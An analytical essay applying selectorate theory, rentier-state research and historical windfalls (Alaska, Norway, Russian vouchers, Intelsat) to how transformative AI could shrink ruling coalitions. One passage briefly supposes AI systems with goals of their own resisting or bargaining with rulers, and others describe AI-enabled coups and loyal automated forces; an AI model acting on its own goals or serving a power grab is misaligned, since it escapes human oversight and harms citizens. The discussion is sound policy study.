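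A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only the recipient enjoys. Public goods, such as clean air or honest courts, benefit everyone in the country. Suppose the leader has a budget *B* and needs *W* supporters. If she pays it out in cash, each supporter gets *B*/*W*. If she spends it on a public good, everyone gets a benefit worth *bB*, where *b* is the value to one person of each dollar spent. Cash pleases the supporters more when

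*B*/*W* > *bB*, which is the same as *W* < 1/*b*

If *b* is 1/10,000, the leader should pay cash to a coalition of fewer than 10,000 people and provide the public good to a larger one. With a budget of $1 million, the choice looks like this:

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the public good to each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,000 | $100 |
| 50 million | 2 cents | $100 |

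The leader in the second row may be as selfish as the one in the first, but she can't win the support of 50 million people by paying them 2 cents each. The value of *b* here is generous, since it makes $1 million of spending worth $5 billion to 50 million people. But even if the public good were a thousand times less useful, she would still provide it, because the threshold would be 10 million supporters and she needs 50 million.

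In the full model, leaders spend on both public and private goods. Providing *g* public goods at a price *p*, and *z* private goods to each of *W* supporters, costs *pg* + *Wz*, so the size of the coalition acts as the price of private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model the value of each kind of good as the square root of its quantity, so each extra unit adds less value. If public goods have no effect on revenue, each doubling of the coalition would then cut the ratio of private goods per supporter to public goods in a challenger's best offer to a quarter of its previous level.

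The size of the selectorate affects supporters' loyalty. Suppose an autocrat relies on 500 supporters from a selectorate of 50 million, and a rival offers one of them a large bribe to switch sides. Once in office, the rival will choose the 500 people he likes best, and the supporter doesn't know whether she will be among them. In the model her chance is *W*/*S*, here one in 100,000. In a democracy it would be about one in two. The autocrat can therefore keep his supporters by paying them much less than the rival offers today, and do as he likes with the rest of the money.

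*Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk published by Harvard's Growth Lab, explains that as the ruling coalition grows, leaders do worse and people outside it do better. Leaders therefore have a reason to shrink the coalition if they can. Companies have coalitions too. If a board of nine can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, he needs only five directors on his side, and pleasing five directors takes far fewer resources than pleasing the public.

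### How well the theory fits the facts

The 2003 book compared many countries and concluded that coalition size predicted growth, civil liberties, literacy and health better than democracy did. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, so the two effects are hard to separate. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's statistical method attributed any effect the two shared to coalition size alone, which amounted to leaving democracy out of the analysis. When they corrected this, 28 of 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high.

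*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepted the criticism of the theory's method but not the conclusion. Its new tests found that coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure and compared it with eight standard measures of regime type. The new measure generally predicted government policy better, even among democracies alone or among non-democracies alone. These results are encouraging, but they would be more convincing if they came from researchers who had not invented the theory.

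Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply that leaders with large coalitions will provide public goods, though such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a group and exclude everyone else. For example, a leader who needs 50 million votes out of 100 million could spend public money on things that only her own voters enjoy.

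A national dividend from AI is a club good from the point of view of the rest of the world, because all citizens of the AI company's home country might receive it while displaced workers abroad receive nothing. Even if selectorate theory is right, a large coalition within one country gives its leader no reason to look after anyone outside that country.

### Why a ruling elite might extend the vote

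Small ruling groups have sometimes given the vote to millions of people, which is puzzling if leaders do better with fewer supporters. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an explanation in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). As Goldstein and Salib summarise it, a rich elite controls taxes, and a poor majority can sometimes threaten revolution. The elite would like to prevent a revolution by promising to share its wealth, but the poor don't believe it will keep the promise once the threat has passed.

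Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the rich receive 70 and the poor 30. The poor can organise a successful revolution about one year in ten. A revolution would permanently destroy 40 per cent of the country's income and leave the poor with the remaining 60 a year. Even if the rich tried to prevent it by giving the poor everything in each year when they could revolt, the poor would receive 100 in one year and 30 in each of the other nine, an average of 37, so they would do better in the long run to revolt.

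If the rich instead give the poor majority the vote, the poor can set taxes in quiet years too. If they use taxes to raise their income to 65, they do better than they would after a revolution, and the rich keep 35 instead of losing everything. This makes the promise credible because the rich can't easily revoke the vote without broad agreement or a coup.

The explanation depends on the poor being able to threaten revolt in some years but not others. If they could revolt every year, the rich would have to keep paying them anyway and wouldn't need to share power, and if they could never revolt, the rich would have no reason to pay them.

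The years before transformative AI could resemble the dangerous year, because companies and governments would still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A promise made in those years to pay people annually might be worth little later, if they permanently lost their bargaining power. They would be safer asking for something harder to take back, such as votes or capital of their own. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), and argues for passing it before governments lose their incentive to do so. But a law can be repealed, so passing the tax early would not by itself solve the problem.

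Bueno de Mesquita and Smith criticise Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving out the possibility that the elite buys off some of the poor. They also object that the threat of revolution comes from outside the model. In their own version, a leader facing unrest can provide more public goods, or can restrict the ones that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. The better choice for the leader depends on where the government's revenue comes from:

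Revenue = *R* + *N* × *t* × *f*(*g*)

Government revenue is *R* + *N* × *t* × *f*(*g*), where *R* is money the government receives without its citizens' work, *N* is the number of taxpayers, *t* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with public goods, *g*. If most revenue comes from citizens' work, a crackdown is expensive, because isolated and badly informed people produce less. If most of it is *R*, the leader loses little by cracking down. In the data, governments with large revenues from natural resources or foreign aid tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by becoming more authoritarian, while others tended to democratise.

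Transformative AI would make *f*(*g*) a much smaller part of the economy. But the income from AI may not count as *R*, since somebody may own the machines and be able to withhold it.

### When leaders stop needing people

The best-known argument that states would stop serving their citizens is in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They distinguish the explicit influence people have on a state through voting from the implicit influence they have because the state can't function without their work and cooperation. They think the implicit influence may matter more, but that it is hard to notice because no state has ever been without it.

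For example, a government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If its revenue came from AI profits, it would have less reason to do either, and it would lose less by taking away their rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that depend on oil revenue as a partial precedent.

Police and soldiers also restrain governments because they can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families and neighbours risks losing their support. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grew. Courts and government offices also depend on human judgement. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, those laws might become too complicated for citizens to use without their own AI.

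Automation can spread through a government without anyone planning it. A country might automate its army because its rivals are doing so, and its tax office because software is cheaper than staff. A leader may also like automated officials because they never build a power base of their own. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money lobbying for more of it, which increases their profit and influence.

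In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and still hold elections, but the elections change little, so people have little say in how resources are allocated. In the worse outcome, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI systems use the same land and resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

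Von Knebel, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose control. That assumption may be too simple, since building AI takes a great deal of electricity, construction and trade, and a government in serious disorder might struggle to sustain all of these.

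Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a more deliberate route. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, some of whom may refuse. A leader would need far fewer human helpers if AI systems loyal to him could do the work of soldiers and officials.

In selectorate theory, such a coup shrinks the winning coalition. Suppose the autocrat who paid 500 supporters $2,000 each could replace 490 of them with machines that cost almost nothing to run. He could pay the remaining ten people ten times as much and still keep four-fifths of the money. The winning coalition could also shrink in a democracy if its leader no longer needed to win elections, however many people remained on the electoral roll.

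### Reasons to think democracy would hold

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think this pessimism ignores how democracies respond to trouble. If AI took most people's jobs, most voters would demand redistribution, rather than just a small poor minority. Politicians who wanted to stay in office would have to tax AI and distribute the money. People would then remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want even if machines did all the work.

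They also reject the comparison with oil states. The comparison comes partly from the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who applied the idea to countries that live on income from abroad and wrote that even a large internal source was not enough to qualify. An oil state typically owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract it. A government that taxes privately owned AI would depend on the owners. If they refused to pay or shut down their machines, the government would lose revenue, much as it would today in a general strike.

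How much this protects the public depends on how many owners there are. If 100 million citizens own equal shares of the machines, a government that angers half of them puts half its revenue at risk, but if ten people own everything, it only has to please those ten. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership, because people could use the money to buy capital. But that works only if the government is already redistributing enough. In a country that began with concentrated ownership and an unresponsive government, ownership could become more concentrated and the government less responsive.

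Goldstein and Salib doubt that concentrated ownership would matter much in a country that is already democratic. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to expropriate it or regulate it heavily, since the company would have few votes and the public would have a lot to gain. In selectorate terms, the leader would still need the support of half the electorate, and taking money from the company to reward them would lose the fewest votes. The size of the winning coalition would therefore protect people even after their work had lost its value.

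That argument assumes that a vote to expropriate the company could be enforced. A parliament can pass the law quickly, but someone has to take control of the data centres, and by then the company's AI may be better at defending them than the government's AI is at seizing them. A president who controls the automated police could also decide to ignore parliament. Goldstein and Salib are right that the size of the winning coalition is what matters, but Kulveit and colleagues ask what would keep it large, as does *AI-Enabled Coups*.

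Goldstein and Salib are undecided about whether people could still revolt. Technology might help a government detect a revolt early, but it might also put powerful weapons into ordinary people's hands. AI systems with goals of their own might also resist a ruler, or bargain with him for a share of the taxes. But systems that disobey a dictator may disobey everyone else as well, and cheap weapons are dangerous even when no government is oppressing anyone. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's later idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one too weak to govern it. They argue that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

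Developed countries already support many people who don't work, including elderly and disabled people. Trammell and Ho explain how such transfers can sustain themselves without requiring the recipients to work. If one rich person stops paying taxes, the others fund a legal system that makes him pay, and each of them keeps paying because the same would happen to anyone who stopped.

But Trammell and Ho note that voluntary giving by robot owners would depend on the same kind of mutual expectation. A shock or a new agreement among the owners could end the giving, and perhaps the tax system too.

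Today's pensioners may also be a poor guide to how people without work would be treated after transformative AI. Pensioners vote, many have children who would otherwise have to support them, and most taxpayers hope to be old one day. Rich countries spend far less on poor people abroad, who can't vote in those countries. This contrast suggests that belonging to the electorate helps people even when they don't work, but it can't show whether an electorate would keep its power if hardly anyone worked.

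### The premises that decide the matter

The two sides disagree less about how leaders behave than about what leaders would need from other people after transformative AI.

| Question | The ruling coalition stays large if | It can shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do automated police and soldiers obey? | They follow the law, and courts and several offices can stop an illegal order | They obey one leader or one company |
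| Who can withhold the government's income? | Millions of people own the machines | A few people own them, or the state does and its leader needs nobody's consent |
| How hard is it to cancel an election or a payment? | Other institutions can block the change and enforce their decision | The leader can ignore them at little cost |
| When do the safeguards begin? | People adopt them while leaders still need workers and soldiers | Leaders only promise them for later |

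The question of obedience probably matters most, because the other safeguards depend on it. For example, shares in an AI company are worth owning only if a court will order the company to pay dividends and someone will enforce the order. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest for an established democracy in which several companies compete and no single person commands the automated forces. It is much weaker for a government that owns the only advanced AI system. They accept that democratic politics might look extremely different in that situation.

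### Cheap copies of voters

A broad franchise has a special weakness if it includes AI systems. A developer could copy an AI in moments and tune its political preferences, whereas a human voter takes about eighteen years to raise, and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that if each AI had one vote, AI voters could quickly outnumber humans, and elections would go to whoever could buy the most computing power.

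Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, and creating and registering an AI voter costs $100. In an election that would otherwise end 52 million to 48 million, the losing side could win by adding just over 4 million AI voters, for about $400 million. For about $10 billion, a single buyer could outvote all the human voters combined. A population of a thousand AIs that doubled every month would outnumber the human voters after seventeen months.

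Such a country would still appear to have an enormous winning coalition, but its leader would need the support of only one person, the owner of the copies. The leader would therefore have no more reason to provide public goods than an autocrat does. The vote would also no longer make a promise of redistribution credible, since a rich person could buy enough votes to cancel it.

As one remedy, Goldstein and Salib discuss excluding AI systems that serve a particular person, since their votes would merely duplicate that person's vote. To apply this rule, officials would need some way to tell an AI with its own preferences from one that someone had trained to claim them. The rule also doesn't settle how to treat AI systems that do have their own interests.

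Another remedy is to cap the AI systems' combined share of the vote. If the cap is 20 per cent, 100 million humans keep 80 per cent however many AIs there are. With 100 million AIs, each has a quarter of a human vote, and with 10 billion, each has one four-hundredth. The cap protects humans as a group, but AI owners would still have a reason to make copies to outnumber other owners' AIs. An owner with 90 per cent of the AIs would control 18 per cent of the total vote. Even if all the other AIs voted against him, he could win with a little over 40 per cent of the human vote.

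Limits on reproduction deal with copying more directly, but each country would have to find and count the AI systems running on its computers. Goldstein and Salib also suggest either requiring copies to have randomly varied political views, so that nobody could manufacture a loyal bloc, or giving new AIs basic liberal values. Random variation seems safer, because whoever decided which values counted as liberal could shape future electorates. Goldstein and Salib expect that a constitution would have to protect many of these rules, since otherwise an AI majority, or a human majority hoping to gain from one, could repeal them. Which remedy is best depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally.

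In a world electorate, countries could gain votes by admitting AI systems as citizens. The limits would therefore have to apply everywhere, and a country with many AI systems would have a strong reason to refuse.

Keeping AI systems off the electoral roll wouldn't stop people from using them to influence human voters. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't yet know which policies it will want. This elite benefits from an evenly divided public, because it then has to persuade only a few people whenever its plans change. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite polarises the public faster, although competition between elites can reverse this effect. A broad franchise therefore protects people better when no single group controls the most persuasive AI systems.

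### Saving for a share of AI labour

People who doubt that anyone will share the gains from AI have a reason to build up wealth now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their wealth on the day transformative AI arrives to determine how much AI labour they control. Total labour in the model stays the same, but AI does all of it, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI.

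The model uses a parameter called lambda (λ) for how strongly wealth affects a household's portion:

AI labour of household *i* = (*k*ᵢ/*K*)^λ ÷ average of (*k*/*K*)^λ over all households

Here *k*ᵢ is the household's capital and *K* is the average across households. *K* cancels out in a comparison of two households, so one with ten times the other's capital gets 10^λ times as much AI labour. Suppose these are the only two households, each used to earn $100,000 in wages, and total wages are still $200,000 just after AI takes over the work.

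| λ | AI labour, richer household | AI labour, poorer household | Wages, richer household | Wages, poorer household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | about $181,800 | about $18,200 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1.0% | about $198,000 | about $2,000 |

At λ = 0, a household's wealth has no effect on how much AI labour it has, as if a government had given every household an AI worker to replace its own labour. At λ = 1, AI labour is proportional to wealth. At λ = 2, a household with ten times the wealth of another has a hundred times the AI labour. Maresca thinks λ could well be significantly greater than 1, because the richest might gain disproportionate control over AI.

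Fast growth would eventually make up for the poorer household's loss of income. If wages grew by 30 per cent a year, the rate at which Maresca assumes productivity would grow, the household would earn $100,000 again after six to seven years at λ = 1 and after about fifteen years at λ = 2. Its share of all wages would stay just as small, and it would need something to live on in the meantime.

Maresca solves the model only for households that all start with the same wealth, so the unequal pair above illustrates the formula and is not one of the paper's results. Even identical households save more to get ahead of each other, but because they all do it, none gets ahead, and they give up consumption for nothing. They also demand higher interest to lend money they could have used to buy capital. With forecasts of AI's arrival from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the one-year interest rate starts at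 about 3 per cent when λ = 0, 9.9 per cent when λ = 1 and 10.5 per cent when λ = 2. With forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, it starts at about 3, 16.3 and 17.7 per cent for the same values of λ.

The exact figures deserve little weight because households in the main scenario save around 80 per cent of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme, and real households mostly don't plan around AI forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases interest rates far more than raising it from 1 to 2, so it matters a good deal whether wealth counts at all.

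Maresca does not model what determines λ, but mentions both markets and politics as possibilities. Selectorate theory suggests that a leader who needed support from half the electorate would prefer a low λ, while one who needed only a few rich supporters would prefer a high one. A government could stop the race early by promising every household an equal amount of AI labour, but only if savers believed it would keep the promise once it no longer needed their work.

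## What earlier windfalls show

Governments have divided sudden wealth before, and their record gives some idea of how far people can rely on a promise to share the gains from AI. Oil, the sale of Soviet industry and the first communications satellites each raised the question of who would own a new source of income and who would vote on it. In nineteenth-century Britain, Parliament widened the franchise first, and public spending could then change in response.

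### Oil money in Alaska, Norway and the Gulf

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians may not spend the principal, but a simple majority of the legislature can spend the earnings. Since 1982 the state has used part of those earnings to pay almost every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in the first year. The state had first planned to pay $50 for each year a person had lived there since 1959, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers.

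For decades a formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings set the yearly dividend paid to residents. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether they could spend some of the earnings on public services, and about 83 per cent said no. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, so residents each received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for money in the annual budget like other state spending. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won office promising full dividends, and in 2019 he vetoed $130 million of the state university's funding before settling for a smaller cut. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

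Alaskans receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund and have a say in how the money is used. For 34 years they used that say to protect the dividend. But when oil revenue fell short, a bigger dividend meant less money for schools, roads or the university, which voters also wanted. Politicians still fight over the dividend every year, but they can't spend the fund's principal unless voters approve a constitutional amendment.

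Norway's government puts its oil revenue into a fund that the central bank manages, and parliament draws on it for the national budget instead of sending payments to citizens. Under a fiscal rule dating from 2001, governments should spend no more over time than the fund's expected real return, which they now estimate at 3 per cent a year. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that compares AI with oil, puts the fund's value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The French research institute Ifri (2026) reports that the fund has grown by around 70 per cent since 2022 and will contribute about $58 billion to the 2026 budget. That is roughly $10,000 per person. Parties have long argued in parliament over whether to use the money for social spending or tax cuts, but they mostly keep to the fiscal rule, even though it is only a political agreement.

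People outside Norway have no vote on how it uses its oil and gas wealth. The state owns 67 per cent of the oil and gas company Equinor, whose net income grew from $8.6 billion in 2021 to $28.7 billion in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices rose sharply. Ifri describes critics who think Norway has done too little for Ukraine with this money, including two Norwegian economists who called the government a "war profiteer". Ukrainians had a strong claim to some of the profits, but they could not vote for the parliament that would decide.

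In the Gulf monarchies, rulers control the oil and decide who benefits. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) describes how they distributed the benefits. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait wanted to give leading families a stake in the new state, so his government bought their land at prices that had little to do with its market value. Saudi kings gave land to relatives, ministers and anyone else they wished to favour, and the government often bought it back. By the 1980s Gulf citizens could also expect free or very cheap schools and hospitals, and usually a government job if they wanted one. But a Saudi prince who ran a ministry could draw on its budget for himself. Kuwait has had an elected parliament since 1963, and its emirs have suspended it several times, including in 2024.

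Foreigners did much of the work in the Gulf states. To practise a trade, they needed a citizen sponsor, who took part of the proceeds. The economy arguably needed the foreigners' labour more than the citizens', yet the citizens got the land and the government jobs. This is some comfort to people who fear losing everything once nobody needs their work. But Gulf citizens are few, and their rulers still depend on them for soldiers, officials and political support.

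Other oil rulers have been far less generous. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion.

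### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried to give its citizens direct ownership of state companies. From October 1992 every citizen, about 148 million people in all, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. They could exchange it for shares at auction, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and many people needed cash more than shares in a factory they knew nothing about. Vouchers usually sold for $5 to $20, so even at $20 each, all of them together were worth only about $3 billion.

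President Boris Yeltsin's government designed the scheme, but it needed factory managers to cooperate, so it gave them very good terms. Most companies chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares cheaply before the public could bid. When the scheme ended in mid-1994, insiders held around two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company. Workers owned many of these shares but rarely voted against their bosses, who gradually bought them out.

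The most notorious concentration of ownership came mainly from a loan scheme rather than from vouchers. In 1995 the government was short of money and Yeltsin faced an election the following year. The government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its stakes in large oil and metals companies as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks auctioned the stakes, often to themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank obtained 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. Some writers now propose banning people from selling their shares in AI or space. A similar ban on selling vouchers would have kept citizens from selling them cheaply, but it would not have stopped these auctions.

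The new owners' position was also insecure. Police arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003, and a state company took over Yukos's main production business the next year. Within twelve years, control of some of Russia's best oil fields had passed from the state to a banker and back, and ordinary shareholders never had a real say.

Kuwaitis also sold their entitlements. Beblawi describes how, during a stock market boom, the government reserved shares in new public companies for each citizen. People who did not want the shares sold their right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Kuwaitis were much richer than Russians were in 1992, so poverty was not the only reason people gave up ownership.

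### Intelsat's votes

The United States could have built a global satellite network alone in the early 1960s. Comsat, the company Congress created for the purpose, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before other countries signed any agreement. European governments considered a rival network but concluded their technology wasn't good enough. Even so, as Forethought recounts in its history of Intelsat, the US government chose to share control. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it needed other governments' consent to put ground stations on their territory.

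The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement on communications satellites in 1964. Members put in capital, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. Their votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimates also included domestic calls of over 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The Americans obtained favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate new ones later.

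| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first, and never below 50.5 per cent | No more than 40 per cent, however much the country used the satellites |
| Support needed from others | Another 12.5 per cent for important decisions; on some of these, 8.5 per cent was enough after 60 days | One vote per country in an assembly of governments; votes weighted by use in a separate meeting of investors |
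| Day-to-day management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Rival regional networks | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The 8.5 per cent rule was chosen to match the combined votes of Canada, Japan and Australia. This meant the Europeans could delay some decisions but not block them forever, while the Americans always needed at least one ally. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

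Talks on permanent rules for Intelsat began in 1969, and the United States gave up its majority when the rules took effect in 1973. British voters who gained the vote in 1832 had been much less willing to share it. The United States may have been more willing because the 1964 agreement obliged it to open talks and it still wanted partners when they began. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and rich countries could use fibre-optic cables, so sharing control was no longer useful to them. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because developed countries had stopped supporting the arrangement.

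### Votes and public spending in Britain

Britain spent less on poor relief in the years after it extended the vote in 1832, although Acemoglu and Robinson's model of franchise extension predicts that poorer voters will use the vote to obtain more redistribution. The Reform Act of that year increased the electorate of England and Wales from about 370,000 to 650,000 men, mostly by adding middle-class property holders. Two years later Parliament passed a new Poor Law that pushed people who needed help into workhouses. Spending on poor relief fell from about £7 million in 1832 to £4 million in 1837. The new voters paid the local taxes that funded relief, while those who received it generally could not vote.

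Parliament roughly doubled the electorate again in 1867, when it gave the vote to many urban workers, and by 1885 about six in ten men could vote. Public spending still grew slowly, from about 9 per cent of national income in 1890 to 12 per cent in 1913, and part of the increase went on the navy. But the purpose of public spending changed as Parliament created public elementary schools in 1870, a pension of up to five shillings a week for poor people over 70 in 1908, and health and unemployment insurance in 1911.

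Historians who compare towns disagree about how extending the vote affected public spending. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta studied spending on water, sewers and similar services in English and Welsh boroughs between 1868 and 1886. They found that spending fell as towns gave the vote to more middle-class taxpayers, and rose where the vote was extended further. By contrast, Jonathan Chapman, who also used town accounts, found that middle-class voters favoured such spending and that it grew more slowly once the poor could vote. Poor tenants may have expected to pay for new sewers through higher rents.

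Britain's experience is weak evidence that a wider vote quickly brings a larger share. It is a better argument for including the people who need the money, since the middle class did not look after them in 1834.

### The rentier state

A rent, in economics, is income from owning something scarce rather than from working. Beblawi calls a country a rentier state if rents dominate its economy, come mainly from abroad, are produced by only a few people, and go mainly to the government. The Gulf monarchies easily fitted this definition. Oil provided more than 90 per cent of government revenue, but no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the workforce produced and distributed it.

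European rulers who wanted taxes often had to grant their subjects some representation in return. A government funded by oil can avoid this bargain. Beblawi writes that with almost no taxes to pay, "citizens are far less demanding in terms of political participation". Citizens also stop connecting income with work and instead compete for the ruler's favour. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the argument about taxes. He found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts, but he found little evidence that it had led people to demand democracy.

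### Whether oil harms democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's oil, gas and coal exports, relative to the size of its economy, with its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy index. He allowed for income, religion, the country's earlier score and whether it was a rich Western state. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Food and other farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and pays them directly.

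The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross estimated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports discovered a field worth $10 billion a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if its income had been $8,000.

Much of this result came from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers can reduce this problem with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he used this method, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their study around such comparisons, using data from as early as 1800, and found no evidence that oil harmed democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant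 countries had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Andersen and Ross pointed out that no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year until 1918, so data from more than half of the period couldn't show how oil affected democracy. Foreign companies then kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

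Andersen and Ross also objected that the count of 53 countries did not compare them with countries without oil. Most of the 53 had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had improved much more over the same years.

There is also a technical reason to be careful with fixed effects. A country's democracy score or oil income usually changes slowly, so most of the useful information lies in the differences between countries, which fixed effects discard. Errors in the data make up much of what remains. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives a formula for how much of a real effect the method can still detect:

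Portion detected = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *r* is the fraction of the variation in a measure that is real rather than error, and *c* is the fraction that lies between countries. If *r* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.75, fixed effects recover only 60 per cent of the true effect. Rosenberg concludes that when an effect shrinks under fixed effects, researchers often can't tell from the data whether it was never real or the method has hidden it. However, Andersen and Ross used fixed effects themselves and still found that oil had harmed democracy since about 1980.

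Later studies mostly find that oil does some harm, but not everywhere. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to predict which countries would have oil whatever their politics, and finds that production impedes democracy and increases corruption. It suggests that simpler methods understate the damage because well-governed countries are more likely to develop their oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

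Brazil is perhaps the cleanest test, because mayors can't change the factors that determine how much oil money their towns receive. Since 1997 a fixed formula has allocated royalties from offshore wells according to each town's location, its population and the oil price. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers about 950 municipalities. Where councils, courts and auditors were weak, the money helped incumbents win re-election. These incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their campaigns.

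*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths but weakened democratic institutions, so many people gained a larger share of the wealth while losing some of their say. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money has harmed democracy since about 1980, mainly where checks on those in power were already weak.

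### Whether AI revenue would resemble oil revenue

Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on AI profits to behave somewhat like an oil state. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI would be worse than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. An oil ruler also still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. The Intelligence Curse accepts that parents may always prefer human teachers, but argues that a government that no longer needs educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools.

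*The Intelligence Curse* suggests looking at where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and the paper would treat AI revenue at such levels as a cause for worry. But Norway's democracy works well, so this figure can't be a good warning sign by itself. *Position* overstates the danger in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The larger problem in both countries is that the ruler currently treats citizens fairly well but they have little power over him.

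Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison, arguing that taxes on privately owned AI are not an external rent. They cite Norway, where a large resource is partly nationalised but the government remains responsive because it needs both voters' consent and private companies' help.

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state does exclude internal rents, but his reason for excluding them may not apply to AI. He reasoned that internal rents depend on a strong productive sector at home. A landlord can collect rent only if tenants grow something, so a country with many landlords must also have many workers, whom a ruler can't easily ignore. If machines did nearly all the work, a country could have a strong productive sector with hardly any workers in it. The owners could still pressure the ruler by withholding taxes, but everyone else would have lost that leverage.

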